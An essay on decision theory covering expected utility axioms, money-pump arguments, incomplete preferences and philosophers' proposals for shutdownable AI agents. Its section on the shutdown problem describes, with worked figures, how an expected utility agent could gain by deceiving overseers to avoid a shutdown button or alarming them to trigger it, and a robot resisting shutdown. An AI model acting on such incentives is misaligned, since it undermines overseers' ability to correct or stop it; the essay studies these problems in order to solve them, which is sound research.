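# Philosophers' theorems on shutdownable AI and the debate over coherence arguments

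## Preferences, expected utility and two problems about advanced AI

Decision theory is the study of choice, especially under uncertainty, and draws on economics, statistics and philosophy. Its standard model is the expected utility maximizer, an agent that behaves as if it assigned a number to every possible outcome, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and chose the option with the highest total. For nearly two decades, people worried about advanced artificial intelligence have built two arguments around this model. The first is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, because any other kind of agent is open to exploitation. The second is that capable agents will tend to resist shutdown. Proponents first developed both arguments in talks, workshop papers and internet forum posts. Since 2023 academic philosophers, most prominently Elliott Thornley,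 have examined them premise by premise, and many of their findings depend on a distinction between two ways of having no preference.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent has preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery whose single outcome has probability 1. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. If an agent wrongly believes that its off switch is broken, then carrying on with its work counts in the theory as a lottery with no chance of shutdown.

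In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) takes weak preference as the basic notion and defines the rest from it in the standard way. An agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y if it prefers X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, which is what "prefers" usually means in ordinary speech. The agent is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other, and has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

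An agent that favours neither of two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. A small change to one of the options can show which. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* uses the choice between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. Suppose you prefer neither at the salaries on offer, and then the clown's salary rises by one dollar a year. If you had been indifferent, you would now prefer the clown job. Most likely you would still prefer neither career, even though you would rather be a clown with the extra dollar than without it, and this means you have a preferential gap. You would be indifferent, however, between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, and adding a fourth bill to either one would make you prefer it.

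The fragility of indifference follows from the definitions if weak preference is transitive (an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z). Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and strictly prefers Y+, a slightly improved Y, to Y. It weakly prefers Y+ to Y and Y to X, so it weakly prefers Y+ to X. If it also weakly preferred X to Y+, then, because it weakly prefers Y to X, it would weakly prefer Y to Y+, which contradicts its strict preference for Y+ over Y. So it strictly prefers Y+ to X, however small the improvement. The derivation fails for a gap, because the agent has no weak preference between X and Y in either direction and transitivity does not apply. A large enough improvement may still close a gap. For example, most people unsure about becoming a clown would choose to if the salary were ten million a year.

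An agent with no preferential gaps has complete preferences. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that having to choose between two options does not make an agent's preferences complete. The agent may pick arbitrarily when it has a gap between the options, just as it may when they are tied. Observers can distinguish the two cases only by also offering the agent improved and worsened versions of the options.

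Ordinary utility numbers cannot represent a preferential gap. Let u(A) be the utility of the accountant's career, u(C) that of the clown's, and u(C+) that of the clown's with the extra dollar. If having no preference means having equal utility, then u(A) = u(C) and u(A) = u(C+), while the preference for the extra dollar requires u(C+) > u(C). No three real numbers satisfy all three conditions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, blames the representation rather than the preferences, since trios of options like this one occur in everyday life.

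Thornley can apply "preference" to software because, in the essay on incomplete preferences and in the 2025 paper, he uses the word as shorthand for behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, similarly defends talk of an AI agent's goals as an increasingly useful way to describe and predict what the agent does. Because Thornley defines preference as reliable choice, he has to define indifference and gaps by sensitivity to small changes, and the resulting definitions differ slightly from the standard ones. The two sets of definitions coincide if weak preference is transitive and if, for every gap, at least one improvement or worsening fails to close it.

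### The four axioms and their theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions on preferences over lotteries that together amount to expected utility maximization.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
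- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. This holds for every lottery Z and every probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y by its lights, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that the slightest chance of it swamps everything else.

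Independence is the condition that people most famously break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a version of the best-known case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote in 2017 for the website Arbital. Most people prefer a million dollars for certain to a 90 percent chance of five million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of five million to a 50 percent chance of one million. But the second pair is the first pair played only if a coin lands tails, with nothing won on heads. No utility function fits both choices. The first requires u(1 million) > 0.9 u(5 million) + 0.1 u(0). Halving both sides and adding 0.5 u(0) gives 0.5 u(1 million) + 0.5 u(0) > 0.45 u(5 million) + 0.55 u(0), which contradicts the second choice.

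According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when the probability-weighted average of u is at least as high for X as for Y. A single gap, even one between two careers that nobody will ever offer the agent, therefore rules out such a function. The function is not unique, since doubling all the utilities or adding a million to each would not change any of the agent's choices. The theorem also does not require the agent to compute anything. If the axioms hold, an outside observer can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, whatever process produces its choices.

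The theorem gives no reason to think that any agent will satisfy the axioms, or that agents that violate them will suffer losses or be exploited. The coin-flip case suggests that many intelligent agents do violate them. Drawing a conclusion about future AI systems therefore requires a further premise.

### From exploitability to expected utility

Thornley traces that further premise to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2009) gives a compact version in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008. He presents the expected utility theorem as showing that any agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or else be vulnerable to losing resources without gaining anything it values in return. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles and burn fuel. Omohundro argued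 that markets and natural selection tend to remove such weaknesses, but only the ones that some competitor is currently exploiting. An AI system able to redesign itself would consider every possible vulnerability and eliminate it unless doing so took too many resources. In the limit, the system would become the rational agent of economic theory. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, Omohundro (2008) writes a little more carefully that self-improving systems will strive for their actions to "approximate rational economic behavior".

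Yudkowsky's essay has become a standard reference for the argument. It opens with the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the slice and the penny was better by the diner's own standards. He presents the example as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" and concludes that probabilities and utilities are the obvious default for describing a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence.

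He qualifies this in two ways that later retellings tend to omit. His conclusion is about how such a system would look to human observers, who might be unable to spot its remaining mistakes. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* includes the same qualification, with a "probably". He also concedes in a footnote that the essay's demonstrations are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". Thornley restates the argument with two premises. The first is that there are theorems showing that agents which do not maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Thornley denies that any such theorem exists.

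Even setting that dispute aside, the choice of examples deserves some suspicion. Circular preferences among cities or pizzas violate transitivity, and the coin flip example violates independence. But the person torn between accountancy and clowning has no circular preferences. Making even a prima facie case that this person stands to lose anything requires a more elaborate sequence of trades, one of the constructions philosophers call money pumps.

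### The shutdown problem

Omohundro's talk also contained an early form of the other argument. A robot that cares only about playing chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it will act to prevent that, even if no one gave it a desire to survive. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned this into a formal problem by asking what utility function an expected utility maximizer with a shutdown button should have. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should also make the agent build only new agents that obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise the agent should pursue its ordinary task.

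The obvious design uses the task's utility function if the button stays unpressed and rewards shutting down if someone presses it, but a reward that is too small or too large can give the agent a reason to manipulate its overseers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent expects 10 units of utility from its task and 4 from shutting down, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its overseers will press the button. Its expected utility is 7. If it gives up 1 unit of task utility to deceive them and so cuts the chance to 10 percent, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If the reward for shutdown is 16 instead, leaving the button alone gives 13, while giving up 1 unit of task utility to alarm the overseers, so that they press with 90 percent probability, gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.3. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that, even when an act lowers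 task utility, a low enough reward for shutdown makes it worthwhile if it makes pressing less likely, and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile if it makes pressing more likely.

They argued that penalties for tampering would not solve the problem, because an agent that could gain from manipulating its overseers would look for kinds of manipulation the penalty didn't cover. Setting the reward for shutdown exactly equal to the most the agent could get by carrying on does work in the simple model. With a reward of 10 in the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10, deception 9.1 and alarm 9.9. But they knew of no utility function that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open. They used the button as a small model of the larger question of how to build an agent that accepts correction, and did not expect engineers to install literal buttons.

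An agent that assigns exactly equal utilities to shutdown and carrying on is indifferent between them, but the slightest improvement to either option gives it a preference. If the task is a little more rewarding than the designers assumed, the agent gains by keeping the button unpressed, and whether it acts on that depends only on how easy it is to interfere. A preferential gap would persist through such small improvements, but no expected utility maximizer has one. The two forum arguments are therefore connected, because if advanced agents must maximize expected utility, designers cannot rely on preferential gaps. Thornley's theorems, which cover a wider class of agents than those of Soares and colleagues, make it possible to ask which condition an agent would have to violate to be safe.

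### Constructive decision theory

That question belongs to neither of the traditional branches of decision theory. Descriptive decision theory concerns how actual agents behave, and normative decision theory how rational agents behave. Thornley adds a third branch, constructive decision theory, which concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that do. About the pizza-eater, a descriptive theorist asks whether people really have circular preferences, and a normative theorist whether such preferences are irrational. A constructive theorist asks whether anyone would want a machine like that and whether anyone could train one. In the 2025 paper, Thornley emphasizes the field's use of simple, formal conditions and sums up the program as borrowing "from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering". He considers the work of Soares and colleagues an early example.

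He expects a solution to the shutdown problem to have three parts: conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them will be safe to shut down, and a training method that produces such agents. Philosophers have long experience with such conditions and proofs, but they would need machine learning engineers for the training. It matters that the conditions are simple. Training an agent to share human preferences may fail because those preferences are complicated, but a condition as simple as transitivity of choice might be much easier to instil.

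The shift also changes what counts as an objection. Some philosophers hold that it is irrational for an agent's preferences to depend on the past, and so irrational to stick to a plan merely because the agent made it earlier. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to an engineer as long as an agent can stick to a plan, which it plainly can. Completeness likewise becomes a design choice rather than a requirement of rationality.

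This move does not fully answer the coherence argument, which was a prediction about how agents would behave as well as a standard of rationality. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove its own weaknesses, whatever its designers had intended. An engineer who trains preferential gaps into an agent therefore still needs to know whether the agent would keep them.

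## How money-pump arguments work

If advanced agents tend to lose their preferential gaps, as the coherence argument predicts, this is presumably because the gaps leave them worse off. Philosophers look for such disadvantages by constructing money pumps, sequences of choices that lead an agent with certain preferences to a sure loss by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses them to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. For each axiom, he tries to describe a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent that violates it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew every offer in advance. He concludes that rationality requires the axiom. As Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems*, such a conclusion is not a theorem, because it depends on substantive assumptions, which differ a good deal from axiom to axiom.

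### The professor and the dean

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money pump in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it. A university has offered a professor a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would also consider an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She will give up $500 for the next most prestigious post, but the $1,000 difference between the highest and lowest posts matters more to her than their difference in prestige. So she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean lets her change contracts for a bribe of $20 each time. She swaps the full professorship for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, and then the associate post for the full professorship. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

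The pump works only if each preference is worth more than $20 to her. Gustafsson assumes more generally that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would give up something, however little, to get the preferred option. Otherwise an agent could avoid every pump by refusing to give anything up. What the agent gives up need not be money. He writes A− ("A-minus") for a version of A that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same.

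### Pumps for agents that look ahead

The dean's scheme depends on the professor treating each offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming may turn an offer down. Suppose the professor knows that exactly three offers are coming and reasons by backward induction, predicting her last choice first and working back to the present. At the last offer she would hold the associate post, having paid $40, and would pay $20 more for the full professorship. Accepting the associate post would therefore mean ending up with the full professorship at a total cost of $60. She would rather be an assistant professor at a cost of $20, so she would refuse the associate post. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between the full professorship for nothing and the assistant post for $20, and she takes the assistant post. She has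 paid once for a job she prefers to the one she had, so the dean has not exploited her.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump for agents that reason this way. The exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) uses an ice-cream seller as its example, but the pump also works with the dean. Suppose he charges $20, and only for the swap back to the full professorship. If the professor refuses the first offer, of the assistant post, two offers remain, and she would accept both and end up an associate professor. If she accepts it, the next two offers can take her back to the full professorship, less $20. She prefers that to the associate post, so she accepts all three offers and pays for the contract she began with.

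In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) aim to remove a weakness in this argument. The professor accepts the assistant post because of what she expects she would do if she refused it. But she thinks refusing would be irrational, and it is unclear why she should trust herself to choose well after acting irrationally. If she expects to make further mistakes, she may reach a different conclusion.

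In their replacement, the payment comes first. The dean offers to leave her alone with her full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange it for the associate post for free, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. The sequence ends as soon as she accepts an offer. She would accept the assistant post if he offered it, so when he offers the associate post, she is choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. Refusing to pay therefore means becoming an associate professor. She prefers the full professorship less $20, so she pays to keep what she already has, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. Because she accepts the first offer, the argument only needs to assume that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, at points she can reach without acting irrationally. If her preferences stay the same when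 a penny is added to every option, the dean can lengthen the sequence until she pays more than a million dollars.

A defender of the professor could argue that the free professorship was never really available to her, since her later self would have traded it away. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences, but he thinks the preferences themselves are irrational. It does not matter to him that such deans are rare. He assumes that rationality cannot be a matter of luck, and concludes that preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The rarity of exploiters is harder to dismiss for anyone who wants to predict the preferences of AI systems rather than judge them.

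### The pump against incomplete preferences

Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploiter at every step, as it does when the professor pays at the start. In a non-forcing pump, the agent is rationally permitted to go along at every step, but is also permitted to refuse at one or more of them.

The simplest pump against preferential gaps is non-forcing. Let A be the accountant's job from the earlier example, A− the same job at a dollar less a year, and B the clown's job. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It begins with A. At the first node it can keep A, which ends the sequence, or swap it for B. If it swaps, it reaches a second node, where it can keep B or swap it for A−. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

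An agent with transitive preferences that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−, so it would refuse the second swap. The money pump works only if the gap between A and B remains when A is made slightly worse. Gustafsson stipulates that every gap survives some worsening of at least one of the two options. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical in this respect, so that if some slightly worse version of A leaves the gap open, some slightly worse version of B does too.

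An exploiter cannot count on this pump, because the agent may keep B at the second node. The exploiter has then only exchanged one job for another, perhaps at a loss. Gustafsson himself considers non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes. To argue for Completeness from this pump, he asks where an agent that ends up with A− went wrong and answers with four premises.

- Irrationality of Single Sourings: an agent that gives up A for B and then swaps B for A−, knowing about both offers from the start, makes an irrational sequence of choices.
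- Rational Decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice at a node is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. The path it took to the node, and the options it gave up on the way, make no difference.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

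Since the whole sequence is irrational, at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. It can't be the swap of B for A−, because A is no longer available by then and the agent has no preference between the remaining options. So swapping A for B was the mistake. If that was a mistake for an agent that goes on to take A−, it is also a mistake for one that keeps B, because later choices don't affect whether the first swap was rational. Rationality therefore requires the agent to keep A at the first node. An agent that is cautious in this way avoids the simple pump.

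Gustafsson then uses the same caution to build a forcing pump. In terms of the two careers, suppose an accountant will receive four offers in turn. The offers end once she accepts one, and if she refuses all four, she keeps her present job at full pay.

1. Keep the accounting job at $1 less a year.
2. Keep the accounting job at $2 less.
3. Take the clown's job at full pay.
4. Take the clown's job at $1 less.

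Assume that a difference of a dollar or two doesn't make her prefer one career to the other. If she reached the last offer, she could rationally accept or refuse it. Refusing the clown's job at full pay therefore risks leaving her with the same job at $1 less, and could not lead to anything she prefers, so caution requires her to accept it. This means that when she considers accounting at $2 less, the alternative is clowning at full pay, and she might choose either. Refusing at the start could therefore leave her with accounting at $2 less, and could not lead to anything she prefers to accounting at $1 less, so caution requires her to pay the dollar.

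### Whether the path to a choice matters

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for this argument and six for his argument against cycles. Oddly, the argument requires the accountant to be cautious even if she is certain what she would do later. She might know, for example, that she always follows a tie-breaking rule that would lead her to refuse the last offer. Gustafsson replies that he derives this requirement without any premise about her beliefs. Her rule would undermine the derivation only if breaking the rule later were irrational, and Decision-Tree Separability excludes that. The case against gaps therefore depends above all on the premise that choice at a node should not depend on the path taken to it.

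The premise is easiest to defend in the professor's case. Suppose she resolves at the start to refuse every offer. When the dean offers the assistant post, she has to turn down something she prefers, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against a preference one holds at the moment of choice. If she revises her preferences to fit her plan, she no longer has circular preferences, and the argument against them has succeeded. She might also come to dislike being pumped for its own sake, but Gustafsson argues that this means caring about a sunk cost.

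The accountant can stick to a plan more easily by resolving to stay in accounting at full pay and following that plan for as long as she does not prefer to deviate. She then refuses all four offers without ever choosing against a preference. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument for Completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow plans in this way, but he denies that it does. The accountant never preferred her plan to ending up as the lower-paid clown. She ruled that ending out only because a better-paid clown's job was available. By the fourth offer that job is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational in her changing course. Rabinowicz argues similarly in *Money Pump with Foresight* that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but that rationality does not require resoluteness because it applies to actions locally rather than globally.

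Even if they are right, it follows only that the accountant may abandon her plan without being irrational, not that she will. An agent with gaps that reliably keeps to its plans loses nothing in either pump against incomplete preferences, and decision theorists have worked out choice rules that achieve this. The professor, by contrast, can keep her full professorship for free only by acting against her preferences. The pumps therefore make a much weaker case against gaps than against cycles.

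### What the other axioms owe to Completeness

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms, including transitivity, all rely on Completeness, so a failure at this step would undermine them too. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference, and that there are other ways to be intransitive. For example, an agent might prefer X to Y and Y to Z but be indifferent between Z and X. One of Gustafsson's remedies is to combine the three options into gambles on three events, exactly one of which will occur.

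| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Gamble 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Gamble 3 | Z | X | Y |

By this agent's standards, gamble 1 gives a prize at least as good as gamble 2 in every event and a better one in event 1. The same is true of gamble 2 over gamble 3 and of gamble 3 over gamble 1, except that the better prize comes in a different event. If the agent's preferences respect dominance, it has a strict cycle over the gambles and the ordinary money pump works against it. But if the agent has a preferential gap between Z and X instead of being indifferent, it can no longer rank the gambles event by event, and Gustafsson can rule out the pattern only by assuming Completeness.

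Part of his argument for Independence survives. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin flip for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning her a coin flip for $3 million. An exploiter offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses and the ticket wins, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin flip, and she knows she would accept. Refusing therefore turns her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so she pays the dollar to keep the ticket as it is. This pump is forcing, and it works whether or not her preferences are complete.

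The money-pump argument for Independence establishes only that mixing two options with a third must not reverse a preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs the stronger condition that the preference persists. If mixing replaces an agent's preference with a preferential gap, the agent violates the stronger condition, and Gustafsson again rules out this case by appealing to Completeness.

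Gustafsson's argument for Continuity relies on all the other axioms, and even then he calls it only "almost a money-pump argument". An agent that would pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of sudden death, however tiny, gets something for its money, though very little. Gustafsson also mentions Stochastic Leximin, a choice rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. An agent that follows this rule violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no exploiter can pump it to a sure loss. So even if an agent satisfies Completeness, avoiding sure loss does not quite require it to maximize expected utility.

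Without Completeness, Gustafsson's arguments still rule out outright reversals like the ticket holder's, and cycles, including those in which all but one of the preferences are weak. An agent can avoid both and still have any number of gaps in its preferences, so that no single utility function represents them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on critiques of this kind to argue that neither humans nor AI systems need to conform to expected utility theory to be rational.

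Dropping Completeness does cause trouble elsewhere in the theory. Incomplete preferences are usually represented by a set of utility functions: the agent prefers one lottery to another if and only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Such preferences satisfy Independence. Suppose someone has no settled way of weighing apples against oranges, so her set contains a function for every w between 0 and 1, worth w per apple and 1 − w per orange. A coin flip between three apples and three oranges has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3w + 0.5 × 3(1 − w) = 1.5, whatever w is, while one apple and one orange for certain are worth 1. But three apples are worth less than the certain pair if w is below one third, and three oranges are worth less if w is above two thirds. She therefore prefers the coin flip to the certain pair, even though she prefers neither of the flip's possible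 prizes to that pair.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this. It requires that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that preferences that are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of options cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and Independence. This conflict is not a money pump, though, because the person who chooses the coin flip has not paid for anything she could have kept for free.

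## Choosing with incomplete preferences without being exploited

Economists and philosophers studied preferential gaps for decades before anyone proposed building them into AI systems. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, a remark that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* takes up. Like the other axioms, Completeness describes real people badly, but Aumann found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. He also showed that a single utility function can give X a higher number than Y whenever an agent with gaps prefers X to Y. But the function also ranks options between which the agent has a gap, so nobody can recover the agent's preferences from it.

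*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), which is unconnected with Thornley's program of that name, lists some ordinary reasons an agent may fail to compare options: the options may be obscure, time may run out, or the calculation may be too demanding. These gaps might close if the agent could think for longer. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang had in mind gaps that no amount of thinking would close. Raz held that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. His test is whether a slight improvement to one, like the clown's extra dollar, makes it better than the other. Chang argues that such options can still be comparable, through a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". More capable AI agents should have fewer gaps if the gaps come only from limited computation, but there is no such reason to expect this if they come from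 the goods themselves.

Philosophers also saw early on that gaps in preferences could be dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses Abraham, whom God has commanded to sacrifice his son. If obeying and refusing are incommensurable, Abraham may reasonably set out and then reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain, which is worse than never having left. Chang described the same structure in 1997 as a money pump in which an agent swaps A for B and then B for A−.

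### Keeping the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a simple rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, which in his model result from uncertain beliefs. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if it rains, and the evidence supports any probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected gain from buying lies anywhere between −$1 and $2, so the agent does not prefer to buy. It doesn't prefer to sell one for $4 either, since the expected gain from selling lies between −$2 and $1. Bewley assumed that an agent in this position does nothing. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes his inertia condition as the rule that an agent leaves a default option if and only if it prefers the alternative.

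Inertia blocks the pump, because an accountant who doesn't prefer clowning never makes the first swap. But suppose she can swap A for B now and B for A+ afterwards, where A+ is her present job with an extra dollar. Inertia then leads her to keep A, although she could have had A+. Looking ahead doesn't help, because once she held B, inertia would stop her from taking A+.

### Several utility functions at once

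Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem that justifies using a set of utility functions to represent preferences with gaps. Such a set exists if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms other than Completeness and the set of prizes meets a technical condition. The set of functions is unique in a well-defined sense.

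Two functions are enough for the accountant. Let u₁ give more weight to security and u₂ more weight to fun, with these invented values:

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: accountant at full pay | 10 | 3 |
| A−: accountant at a dollar less | 9 | 2 |
| B: clown | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank A above A−, so she prefers A to A−. They disagree about whether A is better than B, and about whether A− is, so she has a gap in each case. She can still compare some risky options with safe ones. Suppose she can choose either A− for certain or a lottery that gives her A with probability p and B otherwise. By u₂ the lottery is always better. By u₁ it is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, which exceeds A−'s value of 9 only if p is above 5/6. She therefore prefers a lottery with a 90 percent chance of A to the certainty of A−, but has a gap between A− and an even chance of A or B.

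Economists have since treated incompleteness as a matter of degree. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) propose ways to measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are and show how greater incompleteness affects choices in a simple investment problem.

### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

Thornley answers the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down.

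1. The agent holds A and can swap it for B. It has no preference, so it may do either. If it keeps A, the sequence ends.
2. If it swaps, it has turned down A.
3. It can now keep B or swap it for A−. It has no preference between these two, but it prefers A to A−, so the policy rules out A− and it keeps B.

The agent ends up with A or B. It has lost nothing by its own standards and has never chosen against a preference.

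Thornley's argument that the policy won't force an agent into a choice it disprefers assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C, where B is worse than A and C is worse than B. The policy rules out B, which appears to force the agent to choose C. But by transitivity C is also worse than A, so everything the agent could reach by giving up A was worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

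The economist Michael Mandler had already examined how an agent like this can look irrational from outside. If the accountant faces her choices separately, she may pick B over A on one day and A− over B on another, and she will always pick A over A−. Her choices then form a cycle although her preferences do not, and an observer who recorded only these three choices could mistake her for the professor with circular preferences. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits Mandler's 2005 paper with observing that a consumer with transitive but incomplete preferences may choose in cycles when forced to choose. Mandler called such intransitive choices rational.

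Thornley's policy rules out only choosing something worse than an option the agent turned down earlier, so by itself it prevents losses but not missed gains. It allows an accountant to keep A when she could have reached A+ through B. Thornley gave a more general rule in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, a 2023 forum essay in which John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that preference gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. He objected that they had considered only a "myopic veto rule", under which an agent refuses a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what it already has. This rule is close to Bewley's inertia and has the same drawback.

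Thornley's alternative compares whole sequences of trades. An agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Thornley called this the Caprice rule, after a rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. Roughly, Weatherson's rule permits any option that is best on at least one of those functions.

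The accountant's two functions show why the comparison has to cover whole sequences. If she considered each swap by itself, she could swap A for B because u₂ ranks B higher, then swap B for A− because u₁ ranks A− higher. These swaps would complete the pump and leave her with A−. Comparing whole sequences rules this out, because both functions rank A above A−.

Caprice also protects against Gustafsson's four-offer pump, in which a cautious accountant pays a dollar at the start because of what she might choose later. Only her present job and the clown's job, each at full pay, have no better alternative. An accountant who follows Caprice therefore refuses both pay cuts and may either take or refuse the clown's job at full pay. If she refuses it, she must also refuse the same job at a dollar less, because she has just turned down something better. She can foresee this when she hears the first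 offer, so she has no reason to pay.

### Petersen's invulnerability result

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalized the idea and extended it to uncertainty. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it. An opportunistic agent is also immune to non-forcing pumps, so it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic, although he notes that opportunism already implies unexploitability.

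He assumes that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means that no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one. This assumption is weak, since the preferences need not be complete or even transitive. He also assumes that decision trees are finite, that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through them, and that its beliefs are precise probabilities.

For a single choice, Petersen borrows a rule called Strong Maximality from Bradley (2015). The agent first eliminates any option if it strictly prefers another available one. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a preferential gap between X and Z. It prefers no option to Z, but it eliminates Z because it has eliminated Y. If preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing, because the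 agent would already prefer X to Z.

Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans and also considers past options. At each node, the agent finds the plans still open to it that pass Strong Maximality. If several pass, it avoids any that an earlier alternative beat. Because past options only help choose among plans that already pass, the agent never has to choose against its current preferences.

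This makes the rule more robust than Thornley's simple policy. Suppose the accountant has become a clown and the circus closes without warning, so she must choose between accounting at a dollar less than before and unemployment. Both are worse than the accounting job she gave up, so the simple policy forbids both. Under Petersen's rule she takes the accounting job, because she prefers it to unemployment and so has no tie to break.

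An agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences can't be forced from A to A−, an option it likes less. To force it, an exploiter would need a chain of swaps in which the agent prefers each new option to the one it holds. Together with the agent's preference for A over A−, this chain would form a cycle of the kind that Suzumura consistency excludes. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has foresight, so it applies even to an agent that treats every offer as the final one.

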